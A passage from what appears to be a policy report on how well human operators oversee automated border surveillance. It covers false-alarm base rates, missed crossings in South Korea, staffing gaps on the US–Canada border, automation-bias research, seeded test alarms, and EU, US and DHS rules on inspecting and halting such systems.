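If crossings halve to ten people, the sensor works as well as before, but on average it raises 9.5 true alarms and the same 100 false ones, so precision falls to about 9%. The operator has nearly as much work and finds half as many people. Something similar may have happened on the US–Canada border. GAO found that Border Patrol apprehended an average of 2,081 people a month there in fiscal 2024, and later reported that apprehensions fell in fiscal 2025 and stayed low until April 2026. If fewer people crossed but just as many deer did, the alarms became less reliable even though the equipment hadn't changed.

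Operators learn to dismiss alarms because most are false. With 20 crossings, an operator who assumes that an alarm is false will be right 84% of the time, and the chance that ten alarms in a row are all false is 18%. With ten crossings, those figures rise to 91% and 40%. Operators also find out at once when they have wasted five minutes checking a false alarm, but they may never hear about a true one they dismissed.

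*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events, and that frequent false alarms can then make operators slower and less likely to respond. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, several simulator studies found that false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, but others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. An assessor therefore can't predict from precision alone how a particular team will respond to alarms.

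None of this means operators would do better without the sensor. In the first example, only 1% of the 2,020 movements are people. The sensor discards 1,900 harmless movements and one person, leaving the operator with 119 movements, of which 16% are people.

### Three crossings on camera

South Korea's military has released detailed findings on three cases in which its cameras recorded a man crossing the border and its soldiers failed to stop him in time.

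Early on July 18, 2020, a man who had defected from North Korea went back there by water. Yang reports in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea* that the man got out of a taxi on Ganghwa Island at 2:18 a.m. A sentry about 200 metres away saw the taxi's lights but did not check or report them. The man squeezed past the old, damaged bars of a drain, entered the Han River at 2:46 and reached the North at around 4:00. Surveillance cameras filmed him five times and thermal devices twice, but the sentries took him for floating debris. Eight days later, the South Korean military learned from North Korean reports that he had crossed.

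Investigators then found no thermal footage of that night. The backup recorder had a fault. They recovered 64 deleted files, but none covered the crossing. They concluded that nobody had hidden the evidence, but found three other occasions with neither a recording nor a backup.

*Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer* (Han and Lee, 2021) reports that the second man swam south for about six hours and came ashore on the east coast at 1:05 a.m. on February 16, 2021. Over the next 33 minutes, coastal cameras filmed him five times and the system sounded two alarms. According to KPBS's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours*, a soldier who was adjusting the computerised system took one alarm for an error, and another soldier missed the other because of a work phone call.

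The man crawled under the fence through a drain and walked south along a road. Between 4:12 and 4:14, cameras along a fence filmed him three more times without setting off an alarm, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021). A guard at a checkpoint noticed him on camera at 4:16. Yang reports in *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times* that another 31 minutes passed before the news went out to key departments and officials. Soldiers caught him at 7:27.

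In the third case, on January 1, 2022, soldiers did answer the alarm. The Associated Press (2022) reported that cameras detected a man climbing the border fence towards the North, and that six soldiers went to the spot but found no trace of him. Yang, in *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea Due to Misjudgments*, adds that they only checked the fence for damage. Staff also reviewed the recordings, but the server's clock was about four minutes off, so they watched the wrong stretch of footage. Guidelines required them to synchronise the clocks twice a day, but they had not done so properly. The head of the battalion's control room closed the matter without telling the battalion commander.

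At 9:17 p.m. a thermal device detected the man inside the DMZ. The battalion commander assumed he was a North Korean coming south, which delayed the response again, and by 10:49 the man was in the North.

Reports disagree about when he climbed the fence. Yang puts it at 12:51 p.m. Shim (2022), in *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*, writes that a camera spotted him at 12:51 near the Civilian Control Line, which limits civilian access to the border area, and that he climbed the fence at 6:36 p.m. Shim's version is more plausible because it accounts for both times and places the 9:17 sighting around three hours after the alarm. On that timeline, the military had less than three hours to correct its first mistake, compared with more than eight on Yang's. Shim also writes that six "units" went to the fence, while the other two reports say six people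 did.

| Case | Sensing | Alerting | Judgement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Worked on the river, not at the drain | No alarm reported | Failed: sentries saw debris | None |
| February 2021 | Worked | Partly failed: two alarms in the first eight sightings | Failed: one soldier assumed an error, another was on the phone | Slow: 31 minutes to pass on the news, then a long search |
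| January 2022 | Partly failed: blurred picture and blind spots | Worked at the fence | Failed: staff watched the wrong footage and later misjudged his direction | Prompt at first, but too weak a check |

The soldiers' judgement failed in all three cases, so more cameras alone would probably not have been enough. But the counts of seven, ten and five sightings may make the soldiers look more careless than they were, because the investigators knew what they were looking for and roughly when it had happened. If nearly every dark shape in the river is debris, a sentry who says "debris" will nearly always be right. The investigators' published findings don't give the number of other objects that floated past the same cameras, or how often the coastal alarm sounded without cause.

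Responding to every unidentified object also takes up aircraft and time. In December 2022, the day after sending 20 warplanes against drones, the military detected unidentified objects near Ganghwa and tracked them for three hours with a similar number of aircraft. The objects turned out to be birds, according to *Flock of birds flying near Seongmo Island mistaken for UAV*.

The check at the fence in 2022 was quick but could not have settled much, because a person can climb a fence without damaging it. On the invented night with 119 alarms, each alarm had a 16% chance of being true. If half of all climbers leave visible damage and harmless movements never do, soldiers who find the fence intact can lower that chance only to about 9%. The recording was a far better check, but a clock problem kept staff from benefiting from it.

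### What the military changed

After the 2020 crossing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the commander of the marine division responsible and promised more mobile patrols. Border units also had orders to inspect their drains by August. The 22nd Infantry Division, which guards the north-east coast, still had not inspected its drains when the swimmer came ashore six months later. The drain he used was one of three missing from the division's list.

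The Joint Chiefs then promised to improve discipline, make better use of the surveillance system and inspect drains again. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times* reports criticism that these measures merely repeated promises from the previous July and November. After the 2022 crossing, the military apologised and promised to improve troop readiness and equipment, and President Moon Jae-in ordered a special inspection.

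The 22nd Division's workload had been public knowledge since the 2021 inquiry. Han and Lee report that it guards 30 km of land border and 70 km of shore, while other front-line units have 25 to 40 km of land border. The division had three brigades and no reserve. The Joint Chiefs said they would look at its organisation and equipment. The defence ministry also wanted to give coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard, but Yang reports that the army had tried this in 2014 in one area, where the job needed about 8,600 soldiers and the Coast Guard had about 50 people.

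The best-documented change is to the equipment. Majumdar's *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems* describes a project that began in 2022 to give the 22nd Division and some coastal units new thermal cameras, with AI to analyse the images. The company S-1 supplied the cameras after field tests in 2023 and finished installing them in December 2024. The defence procurement agency says the cameras work well by day, at night and in bad weather, and have reduced the security problems caused by false alarms and ageing equipment. It plans a wider project based on the same technology.

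The agency gave no figures in its statement and had earlier declined to tell the defence publisher Janes more about the cameras. Fewer false alarms would help an overstretched division, but an agency can also reduce them by raising the alarm threshold, which makes the system miss more people. A useful result would give the number of false alarms per night and the share of test walkers detected, before and after the change. Soldiers tracked the North Korean who crossed in July 2025 and guided him out, but one crossing is not enough to estimate how often the system misses people.

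### Unfilled posts on the Canadian border

Better cameras would not help if nobody monitored them. In its February 2026 report on the northern border, GAO found that Border Patrol had filled only 88 of its 115 posts (77%) for the specialists who monitor cameras and sensors. In the Swanton sector, the rate was 57%. Officials from three sectors said that staff shortages in their communications centres reduced their ability to monitor the equipment. Meanwhile, CBP had increased the amount of surveillance technology along that border.

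Each member of a team at 77% strength has 30% more alarms to answer than a member of a full team, and at 57% strength 75% more, so both teams would fall behind if a full team could only just keep up. The specialists also answer agents' radio calls and write intelligence reports, so they will sometimes be busy when an alarm sounds, as the South Korean soldier was. The number of agents who could respond in person had also fallen by about 6% in five years.

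Border Patrol created the specialist job in 2018, at a higher pay grade, because it had struggled to fill the previous version. It had filled 84% of the older posts at the end of that year, so the change did not close the gap. Officials told GAO that specialists leave for better-paid jobs at other agencies, and that some applicants find other work during the long background check. The official in charge of workforce planning said the agency had no plans to improve recruitment or retention and expected the specialists to move on. GAO recommended drawing up such a plan and DHS agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

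GAO did not estimate how many crossings went unnoticed because of the vacancies. An assessor could start by comparing each hour's staff roster with that hour's alarms, since an annual average may hide nights with one person on duty.

### Wrong advice and rare targets

Automation bias can lead operators to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

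Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for errors of commission among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice could be wrong.

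In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often wrong advice changed people's answers, because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

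Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and infer that people distrust good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, so there was nothing to change. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as one would expect if all the easier rounds with AI advice were counted.

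The cadets responded sensibly to information about reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The study can't show that military training caused their better results, and it did not test errors of omission, which matter most when a tower raises no alarm. A 12-minute survey also reveals little about how operators perform in the eighth hour of a night shift.

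Following a machine can also be the easier option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A control room gives operators a similar reason to dismiss alarms if it requires a written explanation for every escalation but lets them dismiss an alarm with one click.

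Operators who look carefully still miss rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. Each compared searches where the target was rare, mostly appearing in 2% to 5% of images, with searches where it appeared in about half. Earlier experiments had found that rarity alone could raise the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

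The combined results suggest that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, as if raising the threshold on a sensor. They don't seem to get worse at distinguishing a target from its surroundings. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which is roughly the position of an operator who checks each alarm and keeps finding deer. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies with large effects seem to have been more likely to be published, so the average effect may be overstated, but its direction is consistent.

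Tiredness adds to this. According to *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, attention can decline within ten minutes in a simple monitoring task. But in experiments where a common target keeps people busy, they still tend to miss a rare one more often. Shorter shifts should therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Green's case against required review

Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its output. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when most of the evidence suggests that they can't. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead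 of showing that the tool works.

Human review also shifts blame to the reviewer. If the reviewer misses the tool's mistake, it looks like the reviewer's fault, although the agency chose the tool and the vendor built it. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed review works. The public would have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

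The South Korean cases support part of this. In 2021 the Joint Chiefs said the "service members in charge of the guard duty failed to abide by due procedures". That was true, but the same inquiry found drains that were missing from the division's list, and the division had an unusually long line to guard and no reserve brigade. The soldier who ignored the alarm controlled none of those things. Senior officers were sometimes blamed too, and in 2020 a division commander lost his post as a result.

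A defender of human review can accept much of Green's evidence but reply that it mostly concerns people working in bad conditions. Green himself says in Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, that reviewers often have many cases and little time. On this view, review works when people have enough time, information that doesn't come from the machine, and the authority to act on their own judgement. Green's article gives some support for this, reporting that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors and that people tend to do better when they decide before seeing the machine's answer.

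The disagreement is over how much a reviewer's performance can improve under better conditions. The research on rare targets supports Green, because professional experience gave no reliable protection. The cadets' results give his critics some support, since they suggest that some groups follow wrong advice much less than others. It would be strange to respond to either finding by removing an armed sentry's human reviewer, because nobody would then stop the shots that followed false alarms. But an agency that relies on reviewers should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors under their actual hours and workload.

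### Testing for time, information and authority

An assessor can test each of the three conditions.

1. *Time.* The control room's logs should show when an alarm sounded, when someone first looked at it, when they decided, and when a patrol set out. The slowest tenth of responses and the busiest hours reveal more than the average does. The clock should run until the news reaches someone who can act, because in 2021 half an hour passed after a guard had already recognised the swimmer.
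2. *Independent information.* For a sample of alarms, operators should record their own judgement from the raw video before the software's label appears. The assessor can then count how often a correct first judgement becomes wrong once they see the label, a measure of automation bias that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes. An explanation from the same software doesn't count as independent. In one experiment, explanations made people accept an AI system's recommendations more often whether they were right or wrong. The inspection should also cover clocks, recorders and backups, since a second source is useless if nobody can find the right minute on it.
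3. *Authority.* The assessor should find out how often operators override the system, what happened after each override, and whether a junior operator can send a patrol without asking. It also matters who may close a case. In 2022 one control room chief could dismiss an alarm without telling the commander.

An override rate doesn't show whether operators dismissed the right alarms. On the invented night with 119 alarms, a perfect operator dismisses the 100 false ones, or 84%. An operator who dismissed 100 at random would have the same rate but would catch only about 3 of the 19 people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues more generally that a test has to measure both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone. The assessor therefore needs to know which alarms were true, and the surest way is to create some alarms for the test.

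A seeded test alarm is a realistic alarm that the assessor plants without telling the operators when it will come. Airports in many countries similarly project images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. The screener learns at once that the image was a test, and supervisors use the results to decide who needs more training. At a border, volunteers could walk past the sensors to test the patrols as well as the control room. If the system is armed, the assessor would first have to disable the weapon.

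The tests may also make operators better at the job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, raising the share with a T to 25%, the students found more of the Ts in the original trials, with hardly any false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making the T seem more common, but that they helped only with targets that looked like them. Tests in which volunteers always walk upright would therefore not prepare an operator to spot someone crawling or lying still.

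On the invented night, 20 seeded alarms would raise the share of alarms worth answering from 16% to 28%. They would also take 100 minutes of a shift that had only five minutes to spare, so an understaffed control room would need more people before it could run them safely. It could use a second reviewer instead. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people read every scan, though other studies disagree about how much a second reader helps with rare targets.

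A small number of tests is weak evidence that operators can answer the alarms reliably. If they answer all 30 seeded alarms correctly, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The assessor should spread the tests over different shifts and months, including quiet periods when operators have stopped expecting anyone. The results should be reported by hour as well as in total.

Some tests should involve no alarm. When the swimmer passed three fence cameras in 2021 without setting off a warning, the only safeguard was a person watching the screens. An assessor can recreate this situation by switching off the alert for one camera, sending a volunteer past it and recording whether anyone notices.

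## Finding out who can inspect the system and stop it

An assessor needs access to plant test alarms or read a control room's logs, and the agency that runs the system can often refuse it. The assessor can ask five questions to find out whether anyone can overrule the refusal, and each answer should name a particular office.

1. *Who holds the records?* The alerts and footage may be on the supplier's servers, in which case the contract determines whether the agency can hand them over.
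2. *Who may see them?* It could be an inspector, a court or anyone who files a request.
3. *Who has to hear about a failure?* The rule should set a deadline and define a failure.
4. *Who can order a halt?* Many auditors can only recommend one.
5. *What can an affected person do?* They first have to find out that the system affected them.

Records can disappear before anyone asks for them, as Border Patrol's tower footage often does. US agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule, but not everything an AI system produces is a federal record. According to the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether material counts as a record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it in a decision. By this test, an alert that agents responded to is more clearly a record than one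 nobody answered, although investigators looking into a death would need the unanswered one. The guidance focuses on platforms that respond to prompts, so it is uncertain how it applies to a tower.

Requesting records also takes knowledge that few people have. In the request that Rosenthal quotes, the artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales gave CBP the coordinates of the tower that might have filmed him and a three-hour period on June 26, 2024. Someone searching for a missing relative would rarely know such details.

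### The European ban on predicting crimes from profiles

The *EU AI Act* (2024) answers most of the five questions for police and border systems, although many of its duties do not apply yet. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that predicts the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict their behaviour. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

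The ban's reach depends heavily on the word "solely". The first version of Chicago's list predicted who would be killed, so a ban on predicting offenders would not have covered it. Later versions predicted victims and offenders together from arrests and other records, which is profiling. But if headquarters staff had adjusted those lists by hand, as they did the first one, the police could have argued that the lists were no longer based solely on profiling. A court would then need to know how often staff actually changed a name.

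Forecasts about places fall outside the ban if they don't assess individuals, and they also seem to be missing from the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, but the requirement probably wouldn't cover software like PredPol's, the best-known example of the problem.

### What the high-risk rules will require

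The high-risk list includes tools that assess whether someone will become a victim of crime or that predict offending without relying solely on a profile. For border control, it includes lie detectors, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people. The iBorderCtrl lie detector would therefore be legal if it met the duties for high-risk systems. A surveillance tower on an EU border would probably be high-risk too, because it detects people.

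Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, document the design, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. If a system causes a death, the supplier must report it to the national supervisor within ten days. An agency that uses the system must generally assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use and keep its logs for at least six months. People can complain to the supervisor, which can order corrections or take the system off the market. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, unless another law restricts this right.

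For police and border systems, the national supervisor will usually be the data protection authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gives the EU's AI Office exclusive control over some systems built on general-purpose models, except those that police and border authorities provide. It also confirms that bodies protecting fundamental rights can request documents through the national supervisor, which must respond without undue delay.

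The Omnibus also postponed the duties for policing and border uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The EU says the delay is needed because technical standards and national supervisors are not ready. This is plausible, since an agency can't easily prove that it meets a standard that hasn't been written yet. But the delay also gives agencies another 16 months to buy systems under the old rules.

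Some of those systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer, because a supplier that lawfully put one unit into service before the cut-off date can sell more units of the same model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Three further exceptions matter for police and border agencies.

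The first exemption is from *two-person verification*. If software picks a face out of a crowd, nobody may act on the match until two trained people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but it puts those used for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Journalists and travellers therefore can't use the database to find out that such a system exists.

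Finally, the Act's *national security exclusion* exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. A gun like the SGR-A1 would be outside the Act. A border tower would be outside only if national security was its sole purpose, which gives governments a reason to describe migration control as national security. The campaign group Statewatch criticises the Act's security exemptions in *Cop out* and points out that the EU agency eu-LISA is building tools that profile and assess travellers.

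### Who decides under the American rules

US federal agencies follow a memo from the White House budget office, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). For every high-impact use of AI, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- write an impact assessment, which someone who did not develop the system must review;
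- monitor the system for harm;
- train its operators;
- ensure human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- offer the people affected a human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact system that falls short.

These requirements are sensible and resemble the European ones. Their main weakness is that the agency itself makes nearly every decision. Its officials decide whether a use is high-impact, and the independent reviewer works for the same agency. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and must normally publish a summary. But the memo gives no one outside the executive branch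 the power to order a halt.

The memo exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and have the chief AI officer's approval. It does not cover AI in national security systems.

### Why the towers are not "high-impact"

The memo presumes that many law enforcement uses are high-impact, including crime forecasts, risk assessments of individuals and the tracking of people. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact uses among those active in DHS's January inventory, and another 46 that DHS had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. One of these was ELITE, the ICE app that maps possible deportation targets. DHS argued that the app's output was only address data.

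DHS also decided that the autonomous surveillance tower is not high-impact. It explained that the software "merely alerts" agents when it detects something of a kind it has learned to recognise (quoted in Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). This is a reasonable point about arrests, because an agent sees the picture, and then the person, before arresting anyone. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so what the tower flags determines where armed agents go.

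The memo's wording favours Froude. Its test is whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision, so a decision can have more than one, and a use can be found high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Its list of risks includes an AI application that "silently declines to take an action", as a tower does when it labels walkers as cattle.

DHS did apply the high-impact label to a Coast Guard tool that detected people in distress in the water, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports. Detecting people on land does not seem to have less impact, since a miss there can also be fatal. Because DHS did not give the towers this label, the memo does not require CBP to test them before deployment, assess their impact or monitor them for harm.

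### What the inventory shows and leaves out

DHS's AI inventory has improved considerably. It listed 67 uses in 2023 and 158 active ones a year later, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The January 2026 edition listed more than 200 and disclosed that ICE had been using the face-matching app Mobile Fortify since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment, a fail-safe or a way to appeal.

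The July update filled in most of the missing safeguards for high-impact uses, but it also removed information. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had written about managing the tool's risks. ICE changed its licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to a "pilot" and deleted every safeguard entry. The new label benefits ICE because pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, although ICE may have had a better reason that it didn't publish. The update also showed that ICE had retired the Hurricane Score, a one-to-five rating of absconding risk that it had used since 2019. DHS gave no evidence of how well the score had worked.

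GAO found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), which adds that the entries contain little about how enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because an entry that reads "in progress" fills a required field without showing whether the safeguard exists.

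The inventory also covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, according to the DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*, so a system missing from it may still exist. The FBI official in charge of AI said the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop.

### A waiver for any rule

In addition to the White House memo, DHS has its own AI directive, which prohibits improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". But since September 2026, the department's chief AI officer has been able to waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that waivers never expire and require no independent review or notice to Congress or the public.

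The directive does say that waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. The White House memo's conditions, such as yearly renewal, should therefore still apply when DHS waives the minimum practices for high-impact AI. But the memo sets no such conditions for waiving the department's own prohibitions, so Bowman's objection is strongest there. The question may soon have practical consequences, because in September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people. ICE says it will check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

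### Fewer people to check

DHS has also cut the offices that would carry out such checks. In October 2025 it dissolved the office that oversaw its largest purchases, saying this would reduce redundancy and make oversight more efficient. GAO had found that the office improved how DHS applied its purchasing rules. By January 2026, officials could not say who would decide whether a programme had met its cost and schedule goals. Oversight of requirements was moving mainly to the agencies themselves, so CBP would largely oversee the requirements for its own towers.

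By May 2026 the department was setting up a new division to take over one of the office's former duties. GAO is still reviewing the new arrangements, which may be harder to run because of staff losses elsewhere. Eight of the 27 major programmes GAO reviewed lost at least a fifth of their staff in fiscal 2025.

DHS made deeper cuts to its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints from people affected by the department's work, including migrants. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's roughly 150 staff. A spokesperson said that this and two other oversight offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue the work that the law requires. An assessor should ask how many investigators remain and how many complaints they closed last year, because an office can exist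 in law without enough staff to handle complaints.

### How Los Angeles and Chicago ended their lists

Oversight of police scoring worked better in these two cities, though slowly. In Los Angeles, the campaign group Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued for records of the LASER programme in 2018, and residents objected to it at public meetings. The civilian commission that runs the police department asked its inspector general for a review. The department suspended its "Chronic Offenders" list that August, before the review was finished. The inspector general published the review in March 2019, and the police chief ended LASER a month later. He dropped PredPol the following year, citing the pandemic's effect on the budget.

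RAND independently evaluated Chicago's list because the federal grant that paid for the list also paid for research. In 2017 the city published a version of the data without names, which journalists could use to estimate how much each input affected the score. The city's inspector general published a critical review in January 2020, two months after the police had retired the list, so the published review can't have prompted that decision, though the inspectors had presumably been asking questions for some time.

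Los Angeles and Chicago each had an inspector from outside the police who could read the internal files and publish what they showed. Los Angeles also had a commission with authority over the police chief, which Border Patrol lacks. GAO can examine Border Patrol's records and has often done so, but it can only recommend changes. By May 2026, DHS had not carried out most of GAO's recommendations on border metrics. The people on the two cities' lists also mostly lived there, and they or their neighbours could vote and speak at meetings, whereas migrants who cross a tower's range cannot.

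### A shopper in Cardiff

In Wales, one man's lawsuit changed how the police could use face recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was Christmas shopping in Cardiff in 2017 when he came close to a police van with cameras that compared passing faces with a watchlist. He encountered the system again at a protest in 2018. With the support of the group Liberty, he sued South Wales Police. He lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, on three grounds:

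1. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.
2. The force's data protection assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe people's right to privacy.
3. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The third ground is the most useful for an assessor. The force broke the law by failing to check whether the software was biased, even though the court had no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges accepted that it might have commercial reasons for this, but held that the police still had their own duty to check. A border agency that buys a classifier without knowing its error rates for different groups is in much the same position.

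The court did not ban live face recognition. It rejected Bridges's argument that the benefits were too small to justify the intrusion. South Wales Police later resumed using the cameras with new policies and independent testing.

Bridges had advantages that a migrant near a tower lacks. He knew where the cameras were because the police had marked the van and announced its use. The police did not dispute his right to sue, even though the software deleted the data of people it did not match. He also lived nearby, had lawyers and risked little by giving his name. A person who has crossed a border illegally may have to reveal that fact in order to complain, and someone who died because of a missed alert can't complain.

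### A challenge without a known victim

In February 2023, the German Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police software combine and search data from many separate files. Hesse was using a Palantir product, while Hamburg had not yet started using such software. People whose data the police search in this way usually never hear about it, but the court let the complainants challenge the laws themselves without proof that an officer had looked them up.

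The court ruled that the police may use such software in principle, but that these laws allowed it in too many situations. Combining files can reveal things about a person that no single file shows, and it can draw in witnesses and bystanders. The court therefore required stricter conditions for more intrusive searches. For the most intrusive ones, the police need specific signs of danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. Legislators can permit milder searches more freely if they limit the data and the methods, for example by excluding software that learns patterns on its own.

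The court struck down Hamburg's law at once. It gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to write a new law and restricted the software's use in the meantime. Hesse amended its law and kept the software, but the ruling narrowed the programme.

In the United States, the same complainants might not have got a hearing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. This requirement can prevent courts from reviewing secret surveillance.

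Military systems are even harder to challenge, partly because the rules for firing a sentry gun are usually secret orders, whereas a court can read a police statute. If the SGR-A1 shot a defector by mistake, the people most likely to sue would be relatives in North Korea, who would almost certainly be unable to travel to Seoul to file a case. The proposed UN instrument on autonomous weapons would mainly bind states and would not necessarily give those relatives a court where they could sue.

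### The case for secrecy

Security agencies argue that disclosure helps the people they are trying to catch. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold law enforcement techniques if releasing them could help someone break the law. The concern is legitimate, because a smuggler who knew which tower was broken on a given night, or which slopes a tower's radar could not cover, could move people past undetected. A detailed test report could also show an attacker which kinds of movement the software misses.

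But the argument justifies less secrecy than agencies often claim. It doesn't apply to information that evaders already have, such as the locations of towers. EFF has mapped hundreds of them using records requests, lawsuits and research trips, and smugglers' scouts can see them from the ground. The argument also doesn't justify DHS withholding its reason for downgrading an identity tool. South Korea's military published minute-by-minute accounts of crossings it missed, even though it guards one of the world's most heavily fortified borders.

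Where the concern is justified, there are three ways to allow scrutiny without giving evaders much help.

*Closed inspection* lets an outsider see everything without publishing it. The EU's AI Act has a version of this for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities develop themselves. The technical documents stay on the authority's premises, but the supervisor's security-cleared staff can see them immediately on request. Its weakness is that the public has to trust the inspector, so it matters who appoints the inspector and whether the agency can delay the findings.

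*Delayed release* works because some secrets lose their value over time. A list of last night's broken cameras is useful to a smuggler, but a three-year-old list mostly isn't, provided the agency has repaired the cameras. Delayed release also requires the agency to keep the records until the release date. A permanent blind spot, such as a valley behind a hill, should stay secret for longer.

*Aggregate figures* show how well a system works overall without showing where it fails. In an invented example, testers walk past each of 20 towers ten times, and the towers detect 164 of the 200 walks, or 82%. If the tests are independent, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A legislator learns a good deal from that figure, but a smuggler can't use it to choose which tower to approach. The legislator would learn much less from one tower's result, such as eight out of ten, because the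 sample is so small.

GAO already publishes totals of this kind. It reported that CBP's air and marine programmes expected about $220 million from the 2025 budget law, but left out the amount for each programme because CBP considered it sensitive. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US tax agency had 126 active uses of AI, 65 of which were either too sensitive for the public inventory or exempt research.

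Publishing even an aggregate figure could do some harm. If CBP announced that its towers detect only 40% of walkers, more people might attempt the crossing, and some of them could die. An agency with poor results therefore has a stronger security argument for hiding them, but also more reason to hide them to protect itself. To deal with this, legislators could require the same test every year, receive the result immediately in a closed session, and publish it after a fixed delay, whatever it shows.

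## Deciding what the failures show about aligning AI

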